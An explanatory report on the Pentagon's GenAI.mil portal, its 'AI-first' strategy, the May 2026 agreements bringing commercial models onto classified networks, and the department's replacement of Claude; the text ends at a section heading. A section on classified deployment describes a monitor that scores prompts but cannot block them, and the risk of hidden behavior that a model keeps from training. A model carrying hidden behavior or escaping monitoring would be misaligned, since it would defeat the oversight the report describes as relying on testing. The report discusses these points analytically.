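# GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy: the May 2026 agreements for classified networks

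## What GenAI.mil is and who runs it

GenAI.mil is the website where United States Department of Defense staff can use commercial AI models for everyday work. It opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and since 31 August 2026 it has also offered versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are allowed to use it.

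GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Classified work runs on separate networks. On 1 May 2026, the department announced agreements with seven technology companies to bring their AI onto those networks, and it announced an agreement with an eighth hours later. The site and the agreements are both part of a program that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out in a January 2026 strategy, with the stated aim of an "AI-first" military.

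### The department and its AI office

The department's legal name is "Department of Defense." Executive Order 14347, which President Donald Trump signed in September 2025, added "Department of War" as a secondary title, and officials and press releases now use it routinely. Only an act of Congress can change the legal name, as Vincent notes in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

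Hegseth heads the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is its chief technology officer and oversees the office that runs GenAI.mil. Cameron Stanley leads that office. Hegseth announced his appointment on 12 January 2026 in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, MeriTalk reported. Stanley came from a national security post at Amazon Web Services, one of the eight companies in the May agreements. From 2022 to 2024 he was the department's chief data officer for intelligence and security, according to the CDAO's *Leadership* page. His principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the office's AI tools would succeed unless the department put its data in order.

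Until November 2026 their office was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It grew out of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department created in 2018 under its chief information officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, replaced the center with the CDAO and had the new office report directly to her. According to DefenseScoop, the CDAO also took in several other teams, including the Maven program, which applies AI to intelligence and targeting.

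On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO down a level and placed it under Michael. The Congressional Research Service, in *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), calls this "an effective demotion". In his memo, Feinberg presented the move as a way to deliver tools faster by putting research, engineering and deployment under one official. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first directed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the troops would conclude that AI was no longer a priority.

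Shanahan turned out to be wrong on that point, as the department opened GenAI.mil to its whole workforce within four months, with Hegseth's personal endorsement. The worry about an extra layer of management is better supported. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly said the arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress then used the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 to require the unit's director to report directly to the secretary. Hegseth has since aligned the unit under Michael too, according to the department's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*.

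In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in correspondence, reports, websites and job titles, and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent points out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) that the new term does not mark a technical milestone, since researchers ordinarily use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that surpass human-level general intelligence. Stanley said that programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted". The office's redesigned website names only Stanley and Mapes, while earlier versions listed other senior officials, and in late November Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was in charge of Maven.

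### Language models, agents and the site itself

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to reply to what a user types. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. They write fluently even when they are wrong, so a false statement can look exactly like a true one.

An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps, often with access to files or other software. In *AI Agents* (2025), the GAO, Congress's audit office, gives a customer service example in which a chatbot can answer a question about the status of an order, while an agent could work with other software to process a return. The GAO adds that there is no universally agreed definition of an agent, which is a reason to be careful with any count of them.

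At launch, the site was essentially a link to the department's own version of Gemini, according to Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. The link opened a chat window. Users can type questions, upload files, return to earlier conversations, or ask for "deep research", in which the model works through many sources before it writes. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists these functions and two others that need more explanation.

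One is answering from supplied documents, called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose a supply officer uploads a long regulation and asks what it requires for storing fuel. Software searches the file for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The other function, web grounding, does much the same with results from Google Search. The department's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), said that web grounding makes outputs reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" (confident false statements), but it gave no measurements. Retrieval gives users a text to check the answer against, but a model can still misread that text. The tool reminds users to double-check its output, according to Joint Base San Antonio.

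In June 2026 the CDAO also began merging GAMECHANGER, an older search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil. The CDAO (2026) announced that it would close the separate application and connect the data to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini.

Agent Designer, the tool for building agents, launched on 10 March 2026 as part of Gemini. Users describe the assistant they want in ordinary language, without programming, and can share it with colleagues. The department's notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, suggested agents that write after-action reports, turn images into memos or help comptrollers analyze financial data. Google's *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026) gives more modest examples, including drafting meeting notes and employee award submissions, and making checklists that break a large project into steps. Much of this is closer to the GAO's description of a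 chatbot than to its description of an agent, because the software writes text and a person decides what to do with it.

The two newer products overlap heavily with Gemini. ChatGPT Mil offers chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are versions of the chatbot that a user sets up for one recurring job. The Department of War recommends it for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Grok for Government lets users choose faster or more deliberate modes, customize workspaces, and store procedures for reuse in "playbooks". The department lists Starshield AI as Grok's supplier.

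When the Marine Corps adopted the site, MeriTalk reported that users may enter sensitive unclassified material, but not personally identifiable information, protected health information or anything classified. OpenAI promised in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that data would stay inside the government environment and that the company would not train its public or commercial models on it.

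### Impact Levels

The department assigns each cloud system an Impact Level (IL), which determines what data the system may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, defines the levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Each level is based on how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss or exposure would cause.

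| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-risk unclassified information |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information: material that is not classified but that law or policy requires agencies to protect |
| IL5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret |
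| "IL7" | Absent from the guide; in common use, top secret and the most sensitive systems |

All three products on GenAI.mil have approval at IL5. To move up to IL6, a service must run on infrastructure physically separate from the supplier's other business, and users reach it through SIPRNet, the department's secret network, or another approved secure circuit.

The department's May 2026 release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, promised AI at both IL6 and IL7 but defined neither level. The German broadcaster DW then reported that both handle information up to secret. The guide sets that ceiling for IL6, but DW is almost certainly wrong about IL7, since a level with the same ceiling would add nothing to IL6.

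The guide does not settle the point directly, because its scale ends at 6 and missions above secret fall under other policies. An earlier edition had a section called "Beyond Level 6", on cloud services for information above secret, but the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History* records its removal "to alleviate confusion". Specialist reporters describe IL7 consistently. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) says it covers top secret information, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. ExecutiveGov quotes Oracle, one of the eight companies, as supporting Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and, separately, top secret environments, without using the IL7 label.

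A product also has to pass a two-stage security review for its level. First, DISA grants a provisional authorization that covers only that product, not the maker's other products. Then the official responsible for the system that will use the product signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk. Neither stage tests whether a model's answers are correct. When the department says that a chatbot has IL5 accreditation and is therefore "secure for operational use", the claim is about data protection.

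### From the services' chatbots to three commercial models

The armed services had built their own chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory made NIPRGPT, named after the unclassified network NIPRNet, and the Army made CamoGPT (Comanse, 2025, in *Army Intelligence*). In July 2025 the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four leading commercial developers, Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, to develop agents for national security work (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025).

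GenAI.mil opened five months later, offering only Gemini. Hegseth emailed the workforce, telling every member to log in, learn the tool and use it every day. The Air Force closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Users lost their chat histories, their files did not transfer automatically, and the Air Force supplied no export tool, according to DefenseScoop. The Army, by contrast, kept CamoGPT and a second system, its Enterprise LLM Workspace, alongside the new site. DefenseScoop reported in January 2026 that the Coast Guard was still improving its own chatbot, Ask Hamilton. Even so, Kelly wrote in March that five of the six military branches had made GenAI.mil their main generative AI platform.

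Adding more models took much longer than the announcements implied. The department signed an agreement with xAI in December 2025 and said that Grok would join the site "soon". On 9 February 2026 it announced a partnership with OpenAI to add ChatGPT. Both products went live on 31 August, ChatGPT after months of security testing, as Nextgov reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). Officials had also promised Anthropic's Claude at the opening, but it never arrived because of a dispute between the company and the department over limits on its use. More than 2 million people used the site in one week that September, according to an official's count in Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

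Accounts written after a model was announced but before it launched are often wrong about what was available. Some articles from as late as June 2026 describe ChatGPT and Grok as already live. MeriTalk's report on the Air Force's adoption of GenAI.mil listed xAI's models as a current offering, and the CDAO's own website named Grok alongside Gemini. OpenAI may have added to the confusion in February, when it wrote of joining "the other frontier AI labs on GenAI.mil" although Google was the only one there.

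The reports with firm dates agree. CDO Magazine still described both products as plans on 22 May, and Kelley (2026) wrote on 2 July, in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, that additions were yet to come. Usage figures from before the end of August 2026 therefore describe Gemini, even if the accompanying article mentions other models.

### The Maven Smart System

Commercial models also reach the military through the Maven Smart System, which people easily confuse with GenAI.mil because the same office is responsible for both. Commanders and intelligence staff use Maven, built by the data-analysis company Palantir, to combine information from many sources, follow events on a battlefield, and direct forces, including choosing targets. GenAI.mil is a general office tool for anyone in the department who reads or writes documents. GenAI.mil is one of seven "pace-setting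 projects" in the January 2026 strategy, while the CDAO lists Maven separately, among the digital programs it supports.

Claude never appeared on GenAI.mil, but it was used on classified networks through Palantir's Maven software before the May 2026 agreements, as Breaking Defense reported. Among the companies the department first chose for GenAI.mil, only Anthropic had models in classified use at that time, according to DefenseScoop. So a report that the military used a commercial model in an operation may well be about Maven, and is weak evidence of how people were using GenAI.mil.

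The separation may not last in its present form. Michael told Bloomberg Government that Google's agents would begin on unclassified networks, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret" (*Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work*, 2026). The CDAO's website already described GenAI.mil as a service for IL5 "and above".

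## What the May 2026 agreements change on classified networks

Before 2026, the Pentagon relied on one frontier model for classified work, Anthropic's Claude, which it accessed mainly through other companies' software. The May agreements gave the department eight suppliers. By early October, according to press reports, the department had stopped using Claude, and officials had named ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as replacements.

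### What the companies agreed to

On the morning of 1 May the department named seven companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. A few hours later its chief technology officer's office posted on X that Oracle had joined them, and the department amended its release, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities*, to list all eight.

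Under the agreements, the companies will "provide resources to deploy their capabilities" at both IL6 and IL7. The department expects the models to combine data faster, give staff a clearer picture of situations and support commanders' decisions. It listed the areas of use as "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations", which cover nearly everything a military does, and gave no example of a task the models would do.

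The companies' products are for "lawful operational use". Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* notes that this standard was at the center of the department's dispute with Anthropic. The release does not reproduce the contracts, so it does not show whether any of the eight companies negotiated further limits.

The release also contains no dates, no prices and no list of which models will come first. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies whose agreements were announced on 1 May were already on contract, while others were still finalizing the details.

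Breaking Defense also wrote that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for both levels, which goes further than the release. The department authorizes individual products, so an agreement with a company cannot by itself authorize any of its products. Federal News Network reported more cautiously that it was unclear when the models would be available or how the department would use them.

### What each company supplies

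On CNBC that morning, Michael roughly divided the suppliers into open-source suppliers ("which is a new effort here at the department"), proprietary model companies, and infrastructure companies "like Microsoft and AWS" (Amazon Web Services).

Customers can use a proprietary, or closed, model only on its maker's terms. The maker of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify a copy. Michael did not say which companies he meant by open source. The most likely are Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, and NVIDIA itself, which publishes open models as well as selling chips.

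| Company | Likely contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed models, the ones behind ChatGPT |
| Google | Closed Gemini models; it also runs a cloud |
| SpaceX | Grok, a closed model; SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026 |
| Reflection | Open models |
| NVIDIA | Chips and open models |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing |
| Oracle | Cloud computing |

Oracle is the clearest case because it published its own statement, in which it described its part as infrastructure on which the department can "build, deploy, and scale any model" (Oracle, 2026). Oracle has ten cloud regions (clusters of data centers) for the US government and its customers. Their services extend up to top secret work and special access programs, which are closed even to most people with a clearance.

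Three of the eight companies make well-known closed frontier models, one or two offer open ones, and the rest mainly supply the machines that the models run on, so the agreements provide fewer than eight replacements for Claude.

### Are these models part of GenAI.mil?

Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* reported that the new tools would be available through GenAI.mil, but the release mentions GenAI.mil only as a sign of how fast the workforce has taken up AI.

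The department wants GenAI.mil on classified networks eventually. Hegseth's January strategy calls for it at all classification levels. Mapes, the office's second-in-command, told Federal News Network that he wanted to modernize GenAI.mil "not just at IL5, but IL6 and IL7", and expected more models "within the next few months".

More models did come four months later, when ChatGPT and Grok joined the site, but only for unclassified work.

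No public report found up to early December 2026 shows a classified version of GenAI.mil in operation, though one could exist without the department having announced it. In September 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) still described GenAI.mil as an unclassified tool and contrasted it with the classified systems, which have different suppliers and deployment methods. The Maven Smart System is the only place on classified networks where officials have publicly described staff using the new models.

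### How a commercial model gets onto a classified network

The most detailed public account of this process comes from a lawsuit Anthropic filed against the department in March 2026. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favor. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the department received, tested and ran Claude, and neither side disputed those facts. Other suppliers may have different arrangements. For example, a news article in the court record describes a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on.

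A company needs a clearance before it can handle any classified work. Anthropic got its top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Large contractors such as Microsoft and Oracle have done classified work for years, but a startup may first have to get cleared.

The company gives a copy of the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and the copy runs on the physically separate infrastructure that IL6 requires. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms. Anthropic's only role in deployment was to provide the model.

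**Testing and authorization.** The cloud provider and the department then test the model. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with baselines and with the answers people would give. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, though it responded to the department's feedback. The tests go beyond the cloud security review, but the court order includes no scores or pass marks, so it is hard to know how demanding they are. The system that will use the model also needs an authorization to operate.

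Unlike Gemini on GenAI.mil, a model on a closed network cannot search the live web. It can use only its training and the documents and databases that engineers connect to it inside the network, so its answers won't reflect last week's events unless someone loads reports about them.

Anthropic cannot fix a Claude model on a classified network by sending a small correction over the internet, as software makers usually do. The network is closed, and Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Someone then has to bring the new copy into the network, and the department and the cloud provider test it again. Until then, the deployed copy does not change.

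Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot change a deployed model or shut it down. In the commercial version of Claude, monitoring software can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a weaker monitor that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A supplier's restrictions are very hard to police on a classified network. Judge Lin called Anthropic's usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical way to enforce. If an analyst broke the policy, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from someone who reported it.

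The government worried about the opposite, that the supplier would have too much control. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behavior during an operation. At an appeals hearing in May, Justice Department lawyer Sharon Swingle said the software could contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

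These are two separate fears. Anthropic gave the district court evidence that it had no means of accessing a deployed model, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Hidden behavior is harder to rule out, because a model keeps whatever it learned in training when it is copied onto a closed network. This concern applies to every model, including those from the companies that signed in May, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The main protection against hidden behavior is testing before deployment.

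### The argument for several suppliers

The first of two reasons Michael has given for using several suppliers is that a supplier may refuse to cooperate. "It's irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," he told CNBC on 1 May, adding that the one partner "didn't really want to work with us in the way we wanted".

His second reason, which does not depend on the dispute with Anthropic, is that the best model changes "every month" and "maybe every week", as he told reporters in September. If the department had depended on a single model and its maker had fallen behind, troops would have been left with a worse tool. He also thinks different models suit different missions. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

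I think the second reason is stronger than the first, at least for classified networks. A supplier that falls out with the department cannot switch off a copy that is already running there. Anthropic did not try to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the department went on using Claude for months after it had banned the company. A supplier can still withhold its next model, as well as help with the current one and permission to use it. That would hurt the department gradually, much as depending on a company that has fallen behind would.

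With more companies competing for the department's work, each also has less leverage to insist on conditions. When Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February, he told them that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it.

### The move off Claude

The department's break with Anthropic shows how hard it is to change models. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. On 5 March 2026 the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks.

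To replace Claude, staff have to remove it from each piece of software separately, according to Scientific American, and the new model has to pass security reviews before it can be used on a classified system. A specialist interviewed by the magazine called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Users also have to adjust, because each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. An analyst who has learned when to distrust Claude has to learn this again for ChatGPT.

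In mid-March Stanley said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). MeriTalk reported Michael as saying that the department had completed roughly two-thirds of the move by June. On 10 September he told reporters that the move was about 90% complete, that Maven had switched "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month.

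The Pentagon seems to have finished withdrawing Claude in early October. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* on the Korean news site iNews24, cited a BBC report of 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. The article put the delay at about two months, but the dates it gave, the end of August and 5 October, are a little over one month apart. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from Spain, also put the withdrawal more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, and noted in its headline that nobody had explained the delay. MeriTalk gave a later deadline, 29 September, which would make the department only about a week late.

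The National Security Agency, which is part of the department, may be an exception. In May, Breaking Defense wrote that the agency was reportedly using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, despite the ban. It is unclear whether that use had ended by October.

The courts did not stop the move. Judge Lin ruled against the designation in August but did not require the department to keep using Claude. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

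The change took about seven months, even though the department had a direct order from the president and other suppliers were eager for the work. This supports Michael's view that depending on one model was a mistake, but suggests that signing more suppliers is only part of the remedy. If ChatGPT and Gemini had already been running alongside Claude, the department could have skipped the wait for security approvals, but it would still have had to rebuild each connection and retrain users.

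Michael said the transition had "been great" and, according to MeriTalk, described minimal disruption. He was responsible for the move, and neither report includes measurements. Federal News Network had reported in May that people across the government widely considered Anthropic's tools superior, and that military users were slow to give them up. The preference for ChatGPT that Michael reported may be real, but he was comparing newer versions of it with a Claude model that may have been months old, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of updates than of which company makes better models.

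### What still depends on a few companies

The department says it wants to avoid "vendor lock", where a customer has to stay with a supplier because leaving would cost too much. The agreements make this less likely for models, but do less to prevent it in the layers underneath and around the models.

Having several models is less of a safeguard if they all run in one company's data centers. If that cloud failed, or its owner had a dispute with the department, the department could lose access to all of them at once. The department has not said which models run in which clouds, so outsiders cannot tell how serious this risk is. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google are all among the signatories, so the department could spread the models across several clouds.

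The department probably has fewer alternatives for chips, since much of the AI industry relies on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA also backs Reflection, so two of the eight suppliers are financially connected. A chip shortage could limit how many people can use the models and how quickly the department can add more, though it would not stop models already running.

Maven's users moved from Claude to other models but kept working in Palantir's software. Replacing Palantir would mean replacing the screens, data connections and procedures they use every day, which would probably be much harder than changing the model.

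Once the department has a copy of an open model, it can modify that copy itself without waiting for the maker. It still needs chips and data centers to run the model, and it would still depend on someone to train the next version.

### The 30-day target

Hegseth's January strategy called for the department to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. ChatGPT took much longer to reach GenAI.mil, even for unclassified work. In June, OpenAI still expected it to launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It launched at the end of August, 203 days after OpenAI had announced the project.

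Hegseth's target runs from a model's public release, whereas the 203 days run from OpenAI's announcement that it would join the platform, so ChatGPT Mil could have launched with a model only a few weeks old. The wait shows how long it takes to bring in a new product, and later versions may go through faster.

Gemini is a fairer test of the target because it was on the platform from the start. Washington Technology reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil in late April. Google had released a public preview in February, so the department took about two months, twice the target. This is a single case, but the target should be easiest to meet with an established supplier on an unclassified network.

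The department has published no dates for classified networks that would allow a similar check. But a higher classification does not always mean a longer wait. Maven had finished its move off Claude months before 10 September, and its users had already tried newer versions of ChatGPT by then. OpenAI's models may well have reached Maven before they reached GenAI.mil.

The target also becomes harder to meet as the department adds suppliers, because each new model needs its own round of testing. If three companies each release a new model every three months, the evaluators must test one a month on average, and repeat the work for every network whose officials require separate approval. The department can hire more evaluators, test less thoroughly, or skip some releases. Skipping releases would break the 30-day rule, but it might affect users very little if the model they already have is nearly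 as good.

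## Hegseth's strategy and its case for speed

The 30-day target for new models comes from a six-page memorandum Hegseth sent to the department's senior leaders on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) released it three days later, on the day he spoke at SpaceX. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists it as one of three coordinated memos from the same day. Most of Hegseth's orders are meant to shorten the time between an advance in commercial AI and its use by troops.

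### The argument

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race. The commercial models behind it keep improving, so the military that learns and fields new tools fastest will lead. He concludes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth bases the idea of a race on a forecast that AI will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". He gives no evidence for this in the memo and does not name a rival country, though a classified annex may do both. He also says the United States is already ahead, so he is worried about losing that lead.

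In *Written Statement for the Record*, his May testimony to a House subcommittee, Stanley (2026) cited expert estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in energy and computing for AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. He also put private spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, as a reason to rely on American industry. These figures suggest that both countries are investing heavily, but they don't show that the United States is falling behind.

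The claim about commercial models is much easier to defend, and few people in the field would dispute it. Hegseth concludes from it that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". Since the department buys these models rather than making them, the quality of its tools depends partly on how quickly it can approve and install new ones.

Rivals may also catch up quickly. In *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, Hegseth conceded that authoritarian governments can copy American inventions and "distill" American models, or train a cheaper model on a better one's answers. If he is right, a better model gives the military only a temporary advantage, which it may lose if it is slow to use the model. He thinks rivals will find it harder to copy America's open research culture, its capital markets and its data from two decades of military operations.

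Hegseth wants what he calls "learning speed", in which teams give soldiers a tool, collect their complaints within days and send out an improved version "faster than the enemy can adapt". A team that updates its software every two weeks gets 26 chances a year to fix problems, compared with two for a team that updates every six months. Frequent updates are an advantage only if the team learns something from each one, which depends on honest feedback and some way of telling whether the new version is better.

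The main military precedent is Project Maven, the effort to apply AI to drone video that began in 2017 and led to the Maven Smart System. Stanley says the strategy turns the lessons of Maven into a plan for the whole department, but he also calls Maven a "seven-year journey". A supporter could reply that the department spent those years learning a method that other teams can now copy. Even so, Maven is better evidence for putting engineers next to users than for setting deadlines of a few months.

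The last step, about risk, is the most contested. In AI research, "alignment" means how well a system's behavior matches what its developers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, so "imperfect alignment" could cover anything from a chatbot that flatters its user to an agent that goes beyond its orders.

There is a good case for telling a large bureaucracy to worry more about delay. Officials may lose their careers for approving a faulty tool, but will probably never hear about it if they hold back a useful one for a year. These incentives tend to make officials too slow, even if each of them acts reasonably. Hegseth made a similar argument at SpaceX, saying that the department had never accepted failure, "which means we never learn". Michael told the House subcommittee that if the United States loses its technological edge, service members "will pay the price in combat", according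 to the transcript in Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*.

However, Hegseth does not estimate either risk, and he makes the same comparison for every use of AI. The comparison is plausible for a tool that drafts award citations, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but it is much less obvious for a tool that helps choose targets, because nobody can take back a strike. The wording also does not specify what speed would be enough.

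### What "AI-first" means

Hegseth uses "AI-first" to mean that staff should ask how they would have designed a task if today's AI had existed at the time, and then redesign it that way. This is more demanding than using AI as much as possible, which is what people often mean by the term. Adding AI to an existing routine does not meet Hegseth's definition. In his speech, he dismissed that approach as sprinkling AI on old tactics "like digital pixie dust".

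Intelligence analysts used to spend 16-hour days watching drone footage for small signs of a threat, and Maven's engineers built models that could flag objects for them. According to Stanley, the models worked but were not enough, because the analysts still had to move between PowerPoint slides and eight disconnected screens. The larger gain came when engineers sat with the analysts, studied how they made decisions, and built the software around that.

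GenAI.mil's best-known success is a less clear example. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps writes an operations order, which tells a corps and its units how to carry out an operation. Such an order used to take six to nine months to write and ran to more than 2,000 pages. With GenAI.mil, nine writers produced one for an exercise in six weeks.

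The corps appears to have produced the same kind of document faster, though Michael called this a "transformation". Planners taking an AI-first approach might start by asking whether a corps still needs a 2,000-page order, or whether each unit could get the parts it needs from a shared, constantly updated plan. Producing the order faster is still useful, but it isn't what Hegseth says he wants most.

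### The seven pace-setting projects

Hegseth chose seven projects as models for how the rest of the department should work. Each is supposed to have one accountable leader, a sponsoring organization, a tight schedule and measurable results. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* sorts them into warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise" work (the department's everyday business).

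Warfighting:

- Swarm Forge runs contests in which technology companies and elite military units try out new ways of fighting, especially with groups of drones that coordinate among themselves.
- Agent Network builds AI agents to help commanders manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.
- Ender's Foundry develops faster simulations, so that the military can try tactics and combinations of people and machines before using them.

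Intelligence:

- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn technical intelligence into new weapons "in hours not years".
- Project Grant aims to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results", which probably means adjusting military pressure on a rival and measuring how the rival responds.

Enterprise:

- GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff direct access to commercial models.
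- Enterprise Agents is meant to produce a "playbook" for building agents quickly and securely and using them in office work.

GenAI.mil had opened a month before the memo. Hegseth wanted to extend it to classified networks and have staff experiment with the models as well as use them for routine tasks. The CDAO later cited the January memos when it announced the GAMECHANGER move.

Enterprise Agents is harder to define because staff can already build their own agents on GenAI.mil, and the department has not clearly explained how the two projects differ. A playbook would presumably cover the more difficult questions that arise when an agent works across an organization, such as which databases it may open, who approves its actions, and who fixes it after its creator moves to another post. In his May statement, Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents under GenAI.mil and did not mention Enterprise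 Agents by name.

### How Hegseth tries to enforce speed

The project leaders must show Feinberg and Michael their progress every month. At SpaceX, Hegseth compared this to a question associated with Elon Musk, "what have you accomplished this week?" He also ordered every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to choose at least three projects of its own to follow the seven. The CDAO ranks these by speed and impact.

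A Barrier Removal Board under Michael meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules not set by an act of Congress. Hegseth's list of possible barriers includes security authorizations, testing, contracting and hiring. He also wants "reciprocity", where one official accepts another's security approval instead of repeating the review.

In a piece on the Hudson Institute's website, Shyam Sankar of Palantir welcomed the board because he thinks thousands of little-noticed internal rules slow the department down. Palantir sells software to the department and would gain from faster approvals, but he may be right about the rules. Critics object that some of these rules exist to catch faulty systems before troops depend on them.

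The CDAO can order any part of the department to release data to cleared users who have a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, who can fix the problem or take it to Feinberg. In practice, this shifts the burden of proof to the office, which could previously delay a request by not answering it. Hegseth said in his speech that, within the limits of the law, officials could respond to persistent refusals by reassigning or firing people or withholding money.

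**Models and software.** Hegseth wants the 30-day target for new models to be a "primary procurement criterion", so suppliers that cannot deliver updates quickly should find it harder to win contracts. He also told program managers to insist on modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect a new part without the original contractor's help. That could make the next change of supplier easier than the move off Claude.

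The CDAO has to measure how quickly each project deploys its tools, how much people use them, and how they affect missions. Hegseth wants continued funding for each tool to depend "principally" on usage and mission impact.

Usage is easier to count than impact, but it can be misleading. GenAI.mil's usage partly reflects Hegseth's instruction to use it every day. Measuring impact would require a comparison showing that a unit did better work with the tool than it would have done without it. If the CDAO cannot produce good impact measures, funding may follow usage almost by default.

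If an exercise or experiment does not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems, the department's budget analysts must review it for a possible "resourcing adjustment". This gives commanders who want to protect an exercise's budget a reason to include AI even where it adds little. The rule could encourage the pixie dust that Hegseth warned about unless the analysts apply the word "meaningfully" strictly.

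He also promised more computing power but set no deadline. In May, Stanley described a plan for an "AI Arsenal" with three sizes of data center. National centers of 100 megawatts or more would train large models on classified data. Regional centers of 10 megawatts or more would adapt models to a particular area. Portable units of up to 1 megawatt would run models near the front, even without an outside connection. Until the department builds the national centers, it plans to use companies' existing capacity.

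### What is new compared with earlier strategies

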